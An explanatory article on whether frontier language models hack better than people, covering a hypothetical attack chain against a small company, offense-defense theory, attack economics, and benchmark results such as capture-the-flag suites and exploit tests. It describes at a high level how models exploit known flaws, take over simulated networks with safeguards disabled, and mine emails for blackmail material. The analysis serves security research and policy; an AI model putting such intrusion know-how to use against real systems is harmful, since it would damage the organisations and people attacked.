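# Superhuman Hacking by Frontier Language Models and the Damage States or Individuals Could Do with It

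## The claim and what hacking involves

Hacking here means getting into computer systems without permission or making them do things their owners didn't intend. People used to need years to learn it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of the work. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers and officials have argued that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time) can hack better than people, or soon will. They have also argued that governments, criminals and even lone individuals could do great damage with these models.

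That argument combines three claims, and a person can believe one without the others. The first is that a model with ordinary tools finds and uses weaknesses in computer systems better than people do. The second is that hostile people can get such a model and make it work for them. Access is not guaranteed, because a developer can keep its best model private. Models on public sale also come with safeguards, which are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules that limit what a deployed model will help with. The third claim is that great damage would follow, even though defenders install fixes, watch their networks, keep backups and can run the same models themselves.

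In Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, the security writer Bruce Schneier distinguishes skill, what a person knows how to do, from ability, what a person can get done. The two once went together. Then skilled hackers packaged their methods as tools, which people derided as "script kiddies" could run without understanding them. Schneier expects language models to widen the gap between skill and ability much further. Developers can put guardrails on the models they host, but these don't constrain open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Schneier also holds that open-weight models, especially several working together, are already as good as the frontier ones. However, the newsletter Import AI (2026) described a study in which the open-weight model GLM-5 trailed the closed frontier in offensive hacking by 5.7 months,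 which is still a short time for defenders to prepare.

### One intrusion from start to finish

Suppose an attacker wants the customer records of a hypothetical company of forty people that sells kitchen equipment to restaurants and has one part-time IT person. Highland Council's *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, a leaflet for organisations in Scotland, divides most attacks into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. The attack on this company goes through all four.

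The survey is mostly reading. The company's website lists its staff, a job advertisement includes the name of its accounting software, and a scan of the company's internet addresses turns up a device that lets employees log in from home. The device shows its software version to anyone who connects. That version has a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The maker released a fix five weeks ago, but the part-time IT person has not installed it yet.

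A flaw is called a zero-day if the maker does not yet know about it, or knows but has no fix. Attackers prize zero-days because nobody can patch against them. This intruder does not need one, because it can use the patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and its installation on vulnerable machines.

Delivery means getting something harmful to the target, which requires an exploit, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability. A ready-made exploit may already be in circulation, but the attacker may instead have only the maker's short notice that the device mishandles certain requests. Turning that notice into a program that reliably takes control of the device is specialist work, so it is important when judging models to distinguish knowing that a flaw exists from being able to use it. The intruder could also skip the device and try phishing, which means sending an employee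 a message to trick them into giving up a password or opening a harmful file.

The exploit works and the intruder is inside the network, but has not gained much, because the login device has few rights over anything else. The intruder looks around again, checking which other machines respond and what people have left in the shared folders. One folder holds an old script with an administrator's password written into it. The intruder uses the password to gain wider rights (privilege escalation), then moves from machine to machine (lateral movement) as far as the server with the customer database. The server has a backup function that can copy the whole database to any address an administrator names, and the intruder uses it to send a copy to an address of their choosing.

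This is the "affect" stage, where the attacker achieves their goal. A criminal might also use ransomware to encrypt the company's files, then demand money for the key. Highland Council warns in its leaflet that an attacker with full access is much harder to detect and remove.

The guide *Common Cyber Attacks*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sorts vulnerabilities into flaws, features and user error. The kitchen-equipment company had one of each: the bug in the login device, the backup function, which worked as designed, and the password in the script. Only the bug is a software defect in the ordinary sense. An attacker who didn't know how to find new bugs could still have carried out most of the attack.

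Hackers use the term "attack chain" for the whole sequence of getting in, gaining wider control of the network and reaching the goal. One failed step can stop the attack, but the attacker can usually try again as long as nobody notices. Nobody was monitoring the network here, whereas a bank would have staff and software looking for events such as an administrator logging in at three in the morning and copying a database. The intruder would then have had to work slowly and cover their tracks, and might have had to give up.

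The links call for different skills, such as writing a convincing email, writing an exploit, and judging how much noise a network's defenders will tolerate. So a model may be better than people at one link and very bad at the next. The Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024) took this approach early, dividing the question of whether generative AI can help hackers by phase of attack and by type of attacker.

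### What "superhuman" could mean

Superhuman hacking means hacking that exceeds some human standard, but people who use the phrase often don't say which one. The lowest reasonable standard is the typical professional, such as a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report how. The best individual is a much higher standard, for instance a researcher who finds zero-days in products that thousands of others have already searched. The best team is higher still, and might be a hacking unit in a state intelligence service or a firm that sells intrusion tools to governments. Such a team can assign a specialist to each stage of an attack, keep zero-days in reserve, buy the target's equipment to practise on and spend months on one victim. Some academics go further and reserve the term "cybersecurity superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best people in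 virtually every branch of the field.

Published measurements began near the bottom of this ladder, some way below the level of a working professional. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The study that Import AI described used a finer scale, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Length here means the time a human expert needs, so a model with a three-hour horizon at 50% succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert three hours. The study included a new set of 291 tasks, with time estimates that ten offensive security professionals helped to calibrate. Time horizons are useful for tracking progress, but they use working professionals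 as the standard and length as a proxy for difficulty, even though some long tasks are merely tedious.

Whether a model is superhuman also depends on what it does better than people: speed, cost, number of targets, breadth or difficulty. Speed matters because attackers race to exploit a flaw during the patch gap, before defenders install the fix. Cost determines which victims are worth attacking. The number of targets matters because a person can attend to only a few networks at once, while a model's operator can run as many copies as they can pay for. Breadth is the range of products, programming languages and techniques an attacker knows. No person knows them all, but a model trained on much of the internet has at least read about most of them. Difficulty is what people usually mean by "superhuman": whether the model can do things that even very good hackers can't.

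A model can be ahead on some of these and well behind on others. In 2024 computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign ran GPT-4 as an agent (a model that uses tools in a loop, acting on the result of each step) and had it exploit known vulnerabilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT can craft attacks based on chip vulnerabilities*, they estimated that the agent cost 2.8 times less than a human expert paid $50 an hour, and added that agents, unlike human experts, are "trivially scalable". These findings support Tom's Hardware's claim that GPT-4 was already better than humans at exploitation only on price and scale. The model was poor at finding new vulnerabilities, which is what the best human hackers are best at. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the safety document released with the model, rated it less effective at this than existing tools.

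How much skill an attacker needs depends on the target. Hacking the kitchen-equipment company didn't require an elite state team. Its weaknesses were ordinary, and a cheap, merely competent attacker could exploit them in thousands of such companies at once. Against a well-run defence ministry, thousands of cheap attempts may all fail, so it matters more whether a model can do what only a few dozen people can. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC emphasises cheap attacks at scale. It thinks AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks.

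### The claim from 2023 to 2026

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI hired outside security experts to test it on roughly each link of the attack chain. OpenAI concluded that the model had "significant limitations" in cybersecurity, which it attributed to GPT-4's tendency to make things up and the limited amount of text it could take in at once. GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to fit within that limit, but it did badly at building exploits for the vulnerabilities it had identified. It offered no improvement on existing tools for surveying targets, exploiting flaws and moving around networks. It was somewhat more useful for phishing, where it could draft realistic messages if given background knowledge about a victim but struggled to work out whom to target.

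Both looked like faults that later models might not share, and a forecast published three months later made the same assumption. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (7 June 2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted that language models would probably be superhuman at hacking, coding and mathematics by 2030. He measured how fast models had been improving and extended the trend, instead of looking at GPT-4 and adding whatever improvement felt reasonable.

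*What will GPT-2030 look like?* estimated that a 2030 model would work at five times human speed, with a middle range of half to twenty times. It also estimated that the organisation that trained the model would have enough computing power for 1.8 million years of human-speed work, which would take 2.4 months at five times human speed. The organisation could also run fewer copies at higher speed. With a fifth as many copies, each would run 25 times faster, or 125 times human speed, so 360,000 copies could each do a year of human-speed work in three days.

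Steinhardt expected models to get better at hacking as their general coding ability improved, and thought they could search large bodies of code more thoroughly than people do. Hacking also suits machine learning better than many jobs do, because it is easy to check whether an exploit works and a model can practise on open-source software without touching anyone's live system. Steinhardt therefore predicted that such a model could launch sophisticated attacks on large numbers of targets in parallel. But Steinhardt warned against picturing a "sped-up human", because the model would fail at some things people find easy, and guessed that it would do only a few days' worth of human work before it needed correcting. The evidence for the hacking forecast was weak at the time, since it consisted of trends in coding and a few reports of ChatGPT writing malware, and nobody yet had a long series of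 hacking scores to extrapolate from.

A post on an AI safety forum in April 2024 described its author's attempt to get GPT-4 to hack in the summer of 2023. The author built a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, and used it to connect GPT-4 to a computer loaded with standard hacking tools. The targets were capture-the-flag practice machines, puzzles that a player solves by hacking in to retrieve a hidden string. GPT-4 chose every command, and the author approved each one before it ran. Out of seven puzzles, picked from about 300 because they were easy, it solved two at least once and none reliably. One successful session cost $2.40 in model fees. The fastest human had solved the same puzzle in two minutes, and the author valued that time at about $8. The author also guessed that a more reliable version of the agent might cost a hundred times more to run.

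The post concluded that a GPT-4-level model could plausibly automate hacking, since so much of the work is patient exploration and knowing many details, but that GPT-4 itself could not yet do it. It was held back mostly by problems all agents had at the time: it made silly mistakes, could not see a screen and ran out of memory. The author expected effective and reliable hacking agents by 2026, mainly because the underlying models would improve. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model as of December 2026, can take over a well-secured simulated company network without human help when its safeguards are off.

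### Ability, use and harm need different evidence

In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier calls this partly real and partly bravado. Even if it was entirely true, the claim was about what they could do, and they didn't take the internet down. Much of the argument about AI and hacking similarly confuses capability with damage, by treating a test result as a forecast of damage or a lack of visible damage as proof that the models are weak.

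A test is evidence of what a model can do under the conditions of that test, and those conditions can make a model look more capable than it is. Cyber ranges, the simulated networks that researchers build for practising attacks, often have no defenders. The one GPT-6.2 Astra took over had no security team watching it, as Thesis9 noted in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders for this reason. A poor harness or a run that researchers stop early can make a model look less capable than it is, so a failed test is weaker evidence of inability than it seems. Test results also don't show whether any criminal has the model.

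Incidents can show that attackers are using AI models. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). This is good evidence that attackers have capable models and find them worth running, and the agency pointed to cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. But it is poor evidence that the attacks required superhuman skill, because the NCSC added that none of the weaknesses exploited were new and that the AI agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. Incident reports are also incomplete, because victims may be unable to tell whether a person or a model typed the commands, and the most careful intruders are the least likely to be counted.

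Harm has to be measured separately. Software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in autumn 2026, but there had been no comparable rise in cyberattacks by late September (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). When the NCSC published its annual report in early November, experts still had not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of vulnerabilities found (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). The "marked rise" that the agency announced three weeks later does not contradict this, because it concerned attacks that used AI to exploit familiar weaknesses. Such attacks can multiply without the total growing much if the same criminals have simply changed their tools.

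A loss figure alone cannot show how much damage language models have caused. Highland Council's leaflet puts the average cost of a security breach at £600,000 to £1.15 million, but that covers breaches of every kind, whoever or whatever carried them out. Attributing part of such losses to language models requires an estimate of what the same attackers would have managed without them. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better a person does with a model than without it. Uplift is likely to be large for a novice who could not have written an exploit at all, and much smaller for a state team that already had one.

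## What theory predicts about attack and defence

When frontier models make flaws easier to find, attackers can exploit them, and defenders who find them first can remove them. Which side gains more depends partly on how many flaws there are, which security researchers were debating long before language models could read code.

### Whether flaws can run out

Schneier (2014) asked in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, every fix removes a flaw an attacker might have used, and defenders can eventually remove most of them. If they are plentiful, attackers and defenders will mostly find different flaws, so the defenders' fixes hardly slow attackers down. Geer (2015) wrote in *The Undiscovered* that removing one flaw from six is a clear improvement, but removing one from six thousand has no detectable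 value.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes a remark by Geer, who thought flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy up the world's supply and have them fixed. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. If so, tools that remove a whole class of easy flaws would help a great deal, even if the total stayed large, and different searchers would tend to find the same flaws. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years until two researchers found it independently within two days of each other.

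In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 workshop paper that became a journal article in 2005, Eric Rescorla had already looked for signs that the supply of flaws was shrinking. If searching uses flaws up, people should find fewer of them in a given program as it ages. Rescorla used a US government index of published vulnerabilities to follow four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, from their release. None showed a statistically reliable decline. Pooling 1,391 vulnerabilities, in a way that exaggerated any decline, gave a half-life of roughly three years, and Rescorla could not rule out that there was no depletion. But nobody recorded how hard people were searching, so a steady rate of discovery could hide a shrinking supply if the search effort was growing.

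*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) did find some depletion of flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security. Later work with more data showed that the depletion began later and went more slowly than Ozment had first estimated. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) suggests a way to reconcile these findings. Flaws can become rare in a few programs that many people study, such as the Chrome browser, while the world's total stays enormous because there is so much code and it changes so fast. Cheap searching could therefore make the best-studied programs quite safe and still leave attackers many flaws to find elsewhere.

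Geer also proposed estimating the remaining supply of flaws with a method biologists use to count frogs. If biologists band and release 41 frogs, then catch 62 a week later and find bands on six, about a tenth of the pond's frogs are banded and the total is around 420. Two teams that search the same program separately can estimate its flaws the same way. The more their finds overlap, the fewer flaws remain. Language models make such repeated searches much cheaper. But flaws that are easy for one searcher to find are usually easy for the next, and copies of one model probably miss the same flaws, so the overlap will make the remaining supply look smaller than it is.

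### What happens when both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that as both sides invest more in searching for vulnerabilities, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later.

A simple version of their calculation shows why. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender independently finds and fixes each one with probability d. The attacker can use only the flaws that they have found and the defender has not fixed, so on average they have N × a × (1 − d) usable flaws. Suppose N is 100 and both sides are equally skilled, so a equals d. If both probabilities are 0.1, the attacker finds ten flaws on average and the defender has fixed one of them, leaving nine. At 0.5, the attacker finds 50 and the defender has fixed 25 of them, leaving 25. At 0.9, the attacker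 finds 90 and the defender has fixed 81 of them, leaving nine again.

Two weak searchers rarely find the same flaw, so at first the attacker can use almost every extra flaw it finds. Past the halfway point, the attacker increasingly finds flaws that the defender has already removed. This reversal happens only if the defender fully closes each weak point it covers and can eventually cover nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast this with missile defence, where every interceptor has some chance of missing, so adding missiles on both sides probably keeps helping the attacker.

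Nine usable flaws may still be far too many, because an attacker may need only one. At a skill of 0.9, the chance that none of the 100 flaws is usable is less than one in ten thousand. Even at 0.99, the attacker has at least one usable flaw 63% of the time. The defender's position therefore starts to improve long before the program is safe. But many flaws give an attacker very little, and a good exploit may need more than one of them, as Geer (2019) points out.

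The formula counts the usable flaws left after both sides have finished searching, so it leaves out the effect of going first. If both sides have a skill of 0.5, an attacker who searches first has 50 usable flaws until the defender catches up. If the developer searches before releasing the program, the attacker never has more than 25. A head start with a better model matters even more. An attacker with a skill of 0.5 gets five usable flaws against a defender with a skill of 0.9, and 45 with the skills reversed. This is the reasoning behind letting defenders use a new model before everyone else.

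The formula also assumes that the two sides search independently, which was roughly true when people did the searching. The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma* reports a RAND estimate that outsiders discovered 5.7% of zero-days over a year. If a defender's chance of finding a given flaw is also that low, both sides are still in the range where extra searching mostly helps the attacker.

An attacker and a defender who use the same AI model may overlap much more in the flaws they find. If the model gave both the same list, the defender could fix everything the attacker found. In practice, two runs of one model give different results. Suppose the two sides always get the same result for 80% of flaws, either both finding the flaw or both missing it, and search independently for the rest. At a skill of 0.5, the attacker would then have five usable flaws instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought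 that automation might increase this kind of overlap and favour defenders. But the benefit depends on the defender running the search, and using a model at least as good as the attacker's.

### The patch gap

Attackers can keep using a flaw during the patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation, which may last for months on machines whose owners are slow to update. So far in this section, a flaw has been treated as gone once the defender fixes it, which leaves out this gap.

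Publishing the fix also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the program before and after the update and see which code changed. Rescorla mentioned persistent rumours that attackers did this even when the developer had released the program without its source code. Rescorla also cited earlier research in which break-ins usually stayed fairly rare while attackers had only a description of the flaw, then rose sharply once somebody had made a tool for exploiting it. A model that can make such a tool shortens the time owners have to install the fix.

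The table extends the example of 100 flaws to a machine whose owner has installed none of the fixes. The last column shows the worst case, in which the attacker exploits every flaw that a published fix reveals.

| Skill of both sides | All fixes installed | All fixes installed, 80% overlap | No fixes installed, attacker's own finds | No fixes installed, published flaws added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
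| 0.1 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 5 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 90 | 99 |

If no fixes are installed, the attacker's position never gets worse as skill increases. The defender's skill at finding flaws even adds to the danger, because the attacker learns of flaws they had missed. Better models could therefore make well-maintained machines safer and neglected ones much more dangerous.

Rescorla used a similar argument to question whether people should publish the flaws they find. Publishing leads to a wave of public attacks, which costs C. Staying silent costs nothing unless a criminal finds the same flaw, in which case victims suffer secret attacks, which cost S, and then the public wave. If r is the chance that a criminal finds the flaw, publishing reduces the expected harm only when r × (S + C) is greater than C. If public attacks would cost $10 million and secret ones $2 million, r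 has to be above 83%. With people doing the searching, r looked tiny, so Rescorla found little evidence that publishing was worthwhile. Language models make it more likely that a criminal will find the same flaw, which strengthens the case for publishing a fix, but they also make the public wave faster and probably more expensive.

### When a small target is worth attacking

Most computers are not especially secure, but their owners often escape attack because it wouldn't be profitable. A criminal who wants money should attack only if the chance of success multiplied by the payoff is greater than the cost of trying.

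If a successful attack on the kitchen-equipment company would bring in $5,000 and one attempt in fifty succeeds, an attempt is worth $100 on average. A person who spends ten hours on it, at $50 an hour, costs $500, so the criminal would lose an average of $400 per attempt and would need a payoff above $25,000 to make a profit. If the labour were 2.8 times cheaper, as the Illinois researchers estimated for GPT-4, an attempt would cost about $180, which is still more than it is worth. But if a model can make the attempt for $10, the criminal gains an average of $90 per attempt and breaks even at a payoff of $500. Attacking a thousand such companies would cost $10,000 and bring in about $100,000 from around twenty victims.

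Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a similar equation in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They value an attack at the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have concentrated on popular software.

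To see whether models could change this, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the source code of 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them severe. Running the model cost $270, or about $14 for each confirmed flaw, not counting the researchers' time. They concluded that attacking these extensions was probably not yet profitable, because each had so few users, but they expected this to change as models got cheaper. Only one developer replied to their warnings and fixed the extension, so it would be unwise to rely on the owners of small programs to look for flaws before attackers do, even when a search costs only a few dollars.

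Models can also increase the profit per victim. Ordinary ransomware treats every victim the same way, because studying each one would take too long. Carlini and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to analyse the emails of 150 employees of the collapsed energy company Enron and describe the people each employee was writing to. The analysis of one man's messages revealed that he was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could have used. Processing all the emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars, so price was again the obstacle. Mistakes matter less to a criminal than to most businesses. If 10% of the attempts fail because the model has produced false information, the criminal loses about 10% of the income.

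Cheap labour will not lower every cost of an attack. *To Burn or Not to Burn* (Geer and Callas, 2017) quotes RAND's view that most of the price of a zero-day exploit comes from its value and the lack of supply, with labour a smaller part. However, the security researcher Dave Aitel has argued, as Geer reported in 2019, that the shortage is of people who can turn flaws into weapons. If Aitel is right, models that write exploits will increase the supply, which should also lower the part of the price that comes from scarcity. Criminals would still have to collect the money and avoid arrest, and cheaper hacking helps little with either.

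Defenders also pay for models, and may have to run them on far more systems than attackers do. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2025) warns that the most capable models could become too expensive for defenders to run on everything they have to protect. Attackers could still afford to run them on one promising part. The problem is smaller for software developers, because one search and one fix can protect every customer who installs the update. But it is serious for defenders looking for weak passwords and careless settings, because these differ from one organisation to the next.

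### Technical problems and organisational ones

Some officials think attackers have an advantage that has little to do with the number of flaws. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can. Martin reports that Chismon began with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' problems are always political.

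An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit either works or doesn't. It can keep trying, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's agent has no such clear signal, since a quiet network may still contain an intruder nobody has noticed. It also works on systems that people are using, where a bad patch could cut off every employee who works from home, or a new firewall rule could stop the company from taking orders. The company's board may see little difference between such an outage and an attack. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, so the defence can act only as fast as that person. For now, Chismon recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports of new threats, and judging riskier ones by how far their effects reach and whether someone can undo them.

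The opposing case is that defenders can search their own code first. Developers have the source code, can test a program before anyone else sees it, and can repair a flaw without touching a customer's live system. They also get nearly as clear a signal as attackers do, because they can check whether an exploit works before the repair and fails after it. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which accompanied a joint post with the NCSC, argues more broadly that AI could greatly improve defence by hardening systems and detecting threats.

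Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tested frontier models' hacking abilities, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in 2026 that defenders had so far gained more than attackers. He said defenders were fixing tens of thousands of flaws that AI had found, while attackers still relied mainly on tricking people and on known bugs. He also argued that the US government should have let companies release their strongest models sooner.

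Chismon and Saxe can both be right, because they mostly discuss different stages of the work. Searching code is a technical problem for defenders too, and models are quickly making it easier. But when defenders install the fixes, they have to deal with managers, old equipment and the fear of breaking something. If discovery speeds up and installation does not, the result for many organisations will look like the right-hand side of the table. Models could help test and install updates, but somebody still has to give them permission.

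### Why access is not yet damage

An intruder who controls a network may still achieve little. Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 left hundreds of thousands of people without electricity, according to Withers, but Saxe recalls that in one such attack the operators restored power after about four hours by switching to manual control. Cyberattacks also played a much smaller part in Russia's 2022 invasion than the decisive one many experts had expected. Withers says this is partly because a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which makes it hard to time to a military operation.

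*The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, offers a more general explanation. Attackers want to act quickly, cause intense effects and keep control, and Maschmeyer argues that getting more of one usually means giving up some of the others. They have to work unnoticed in somebody else's system, which they only partly understand. If they hurry, they have less time to learn how it works, so they are more likely to achieve little or break something by accident. Serious physical damage takes longer to prepare, which gives the defender more time to notice. The NotPetya malware of 2017 is an example of attackers losing control. It was aimed at Ukrainian businesses but spread around the world and caused over $10 billion in damage.

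Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security, argued in 2017 that cyberspace has no single balance between attack and defence. In Slayton's view, the balance depends on each side's goals, how much they value them, and how well their organisations manage complicated technology. Attackers often win because their goals are simple and their victims are badly run. Causing precise physical effects can be much more expensive. Stuxnet, the US-Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear programme, used four zero-days, and Slayton estimated that it very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise define the balance relative to a particular goal, form of conflict and set of actors. Even when both sides use the same model, the attacker can therefore have the advantage in stealing a small company's database but not in disabling a well-guarded factory.

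AI weakens the part of Maschmeyer's argument that rests on human labour. An agent can study an unfamiliar system far faster than a person, and many copies can prepare attacks on many targets at once, which could shorten the months of planning. AI helps attackers less with control. Saxe said that models could now carry out the whole attack chain, though not stealthily. A faster agent can also make mistakes faster, and a model can't stop engineers from switching to manual operation. Withers expects unreliable AI to favour attackers who tolerate collateral damage, since they lose less when it goes wrong. A gang or government that doesn't mind where the damage spreads can do without much control, but spies who have to stay hidden for years still need it.

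## Tests on single hacking tasks

Any forecast of how attack and defence will balance depends on how skilled the models are at hacking. Testers usually measure this by giving a model one hacking task at a time, under fixed conditions, and counting how many it solves. They can repeat these tests cheaply on each new model, so the tests provide the longest record of progress.

### How the tests work

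For a capture-the-flag task, a tester sets up a small simulated system with a weakness and hides a string, called the flag, where only somebody who exploits the weakness can read it. A harness gives the model the goal, the rules and tools such as a command line. Testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) allow a model to attack the target but not, for instance, the computer that runs the test, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The run ends when the model finds the flag or uses up its budget, which testers often set in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

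A program can check the flag, so nobody has to judge whether the hack worked. But a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task and either average the results or count the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The second method can give a much higher score. A model with a 40% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, if the attempts are independent.

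Exploit-writing tests identify the flaw for the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the developers' fix, but no working exploit. It earns credit in 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own choosing, so it can score well above zero without finishing an exploit.

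In vulnerability-finding tests, the model gets a program or a website and has to find the flaw without being told what it is. The tester then has to check whatever the model reports. These tests should also count false alarms, since a model that calls every program vulnerable would miss no flaws.

### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

The Illinois study that estimated GPT-4's cost advantage over a human expert tested whether the model could write exploits. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 publicly known flaws in open-source software and recreated them on isolated machines. Their harness, only 91 lines of code, gave GPT-4 a web browser, a command line, web search and the public description of each flaw.

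GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87%, in at least one of five attempts. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 40%. GPT-3.5, eight open-weight models and two standard security scanners exploited none. When the researchers removed the descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified five flaws but exploited only one. Fang and colleagues noticed that it tended to keep trying variations of one type of attack instead of moving on to another.

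They had already tested GPT-4 on websites built for practice. According to the summary in *Agentic AI Security* (2025), GPT-4 broke into some of the sites without knowing their flaws beforehand, but did much worse without reference documents or detailed instructions.

In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), the security researcher Chris Rohlf disputed the conclusions drawn from the 15 flaws. He found public exploits for 11 of them, mostly a few lines long and linked from the official US vulnerability database, so an agent with web search could have looked them up. GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but it could still have found the exploits by searching. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw and no web access, it failed because the description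 left out a detail that the public exploits contained. The original researchers withheld their instructions to the model and released neither code nor transcripts, so outsiders could not check whether the agent had looked up the exploits.

The sample was also small and far from random. People report thousands of flaws each year, but the researchers could use only those in open-source programs that they managed to get running. Even for a random sample of 15, a score of 87% would be compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 96%.

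Rohlf's objection makes the study weak evidence that GPT-4 could write exploits. The study is still good evidence that a model in 2024 could cheaply find a published exploit and make it run, as "script kiddies" have always done. The objection matters less to the owner of an unpatched machine, who is no better off if the attacker copied the exploit.

In 2026 Anthropic gave 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted to a small group of users. The model built working exploits from eight of them without human help. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 known flaws had taken a month or more to exploit.

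### AISI's task suite

AISI's own collection of capture-the-flag tasks had 95 tasks in spring 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the collection's four levels, which are based on the experience a person would typically need. The lowest level suits somebody with a technical background but little knowledge of security. Apprentice tasks call for roughly one to three years of security experience, practitioner tasks for three to ten, and expert tasks for more than ten. The harder tasks include taking apart programs without their source code, exploiting errors in how a program handles memory, breaking encryption and unpacking disguised malware.

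OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% on the expert tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, so the test does not show which of the two is better. Both scored well above GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%), which had been at or near the frontier shortly before.

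Expert-level tasks usually take an expert to solve. A model that solves 71% of them has skills that few people have, but it is not necessarily better than those people, because the score does not measure how many of the tasks a given expert would solve, or how quickly.

The easier levels are what researchers call saturated, meaning the best models score so close to 100% that the tests can no longer distinguish between them or measure further progress. Every frontier model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 99% at practitioner level. In 2023 the best models could complete only apprentice tasks, and the AI Security Institute first saw a model complete an expert task in 2025.

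Scores on public tests have risen too. On Cybench, a widely used set of hacking puzzles, the best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said the firm's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test because it was saturated.

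### Real products with no planted flaw

Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI developers, designed a harder test, *FrontierCyber*, around real products. Each challenge gives the model a target like a phone, a database or image-processing software, with a fixed starting position and a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file. Irregular doesn't plant flaws or suggest a route. Some challenges use the latest version of a product, so the model may need to find a zero-day. Others use an older version with a known flaw. In both cases, success reveals a hidden string, much as in capture the flag.

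Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 86 of the 226 challenges and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular groups the challenges by how hard it expects them to be.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

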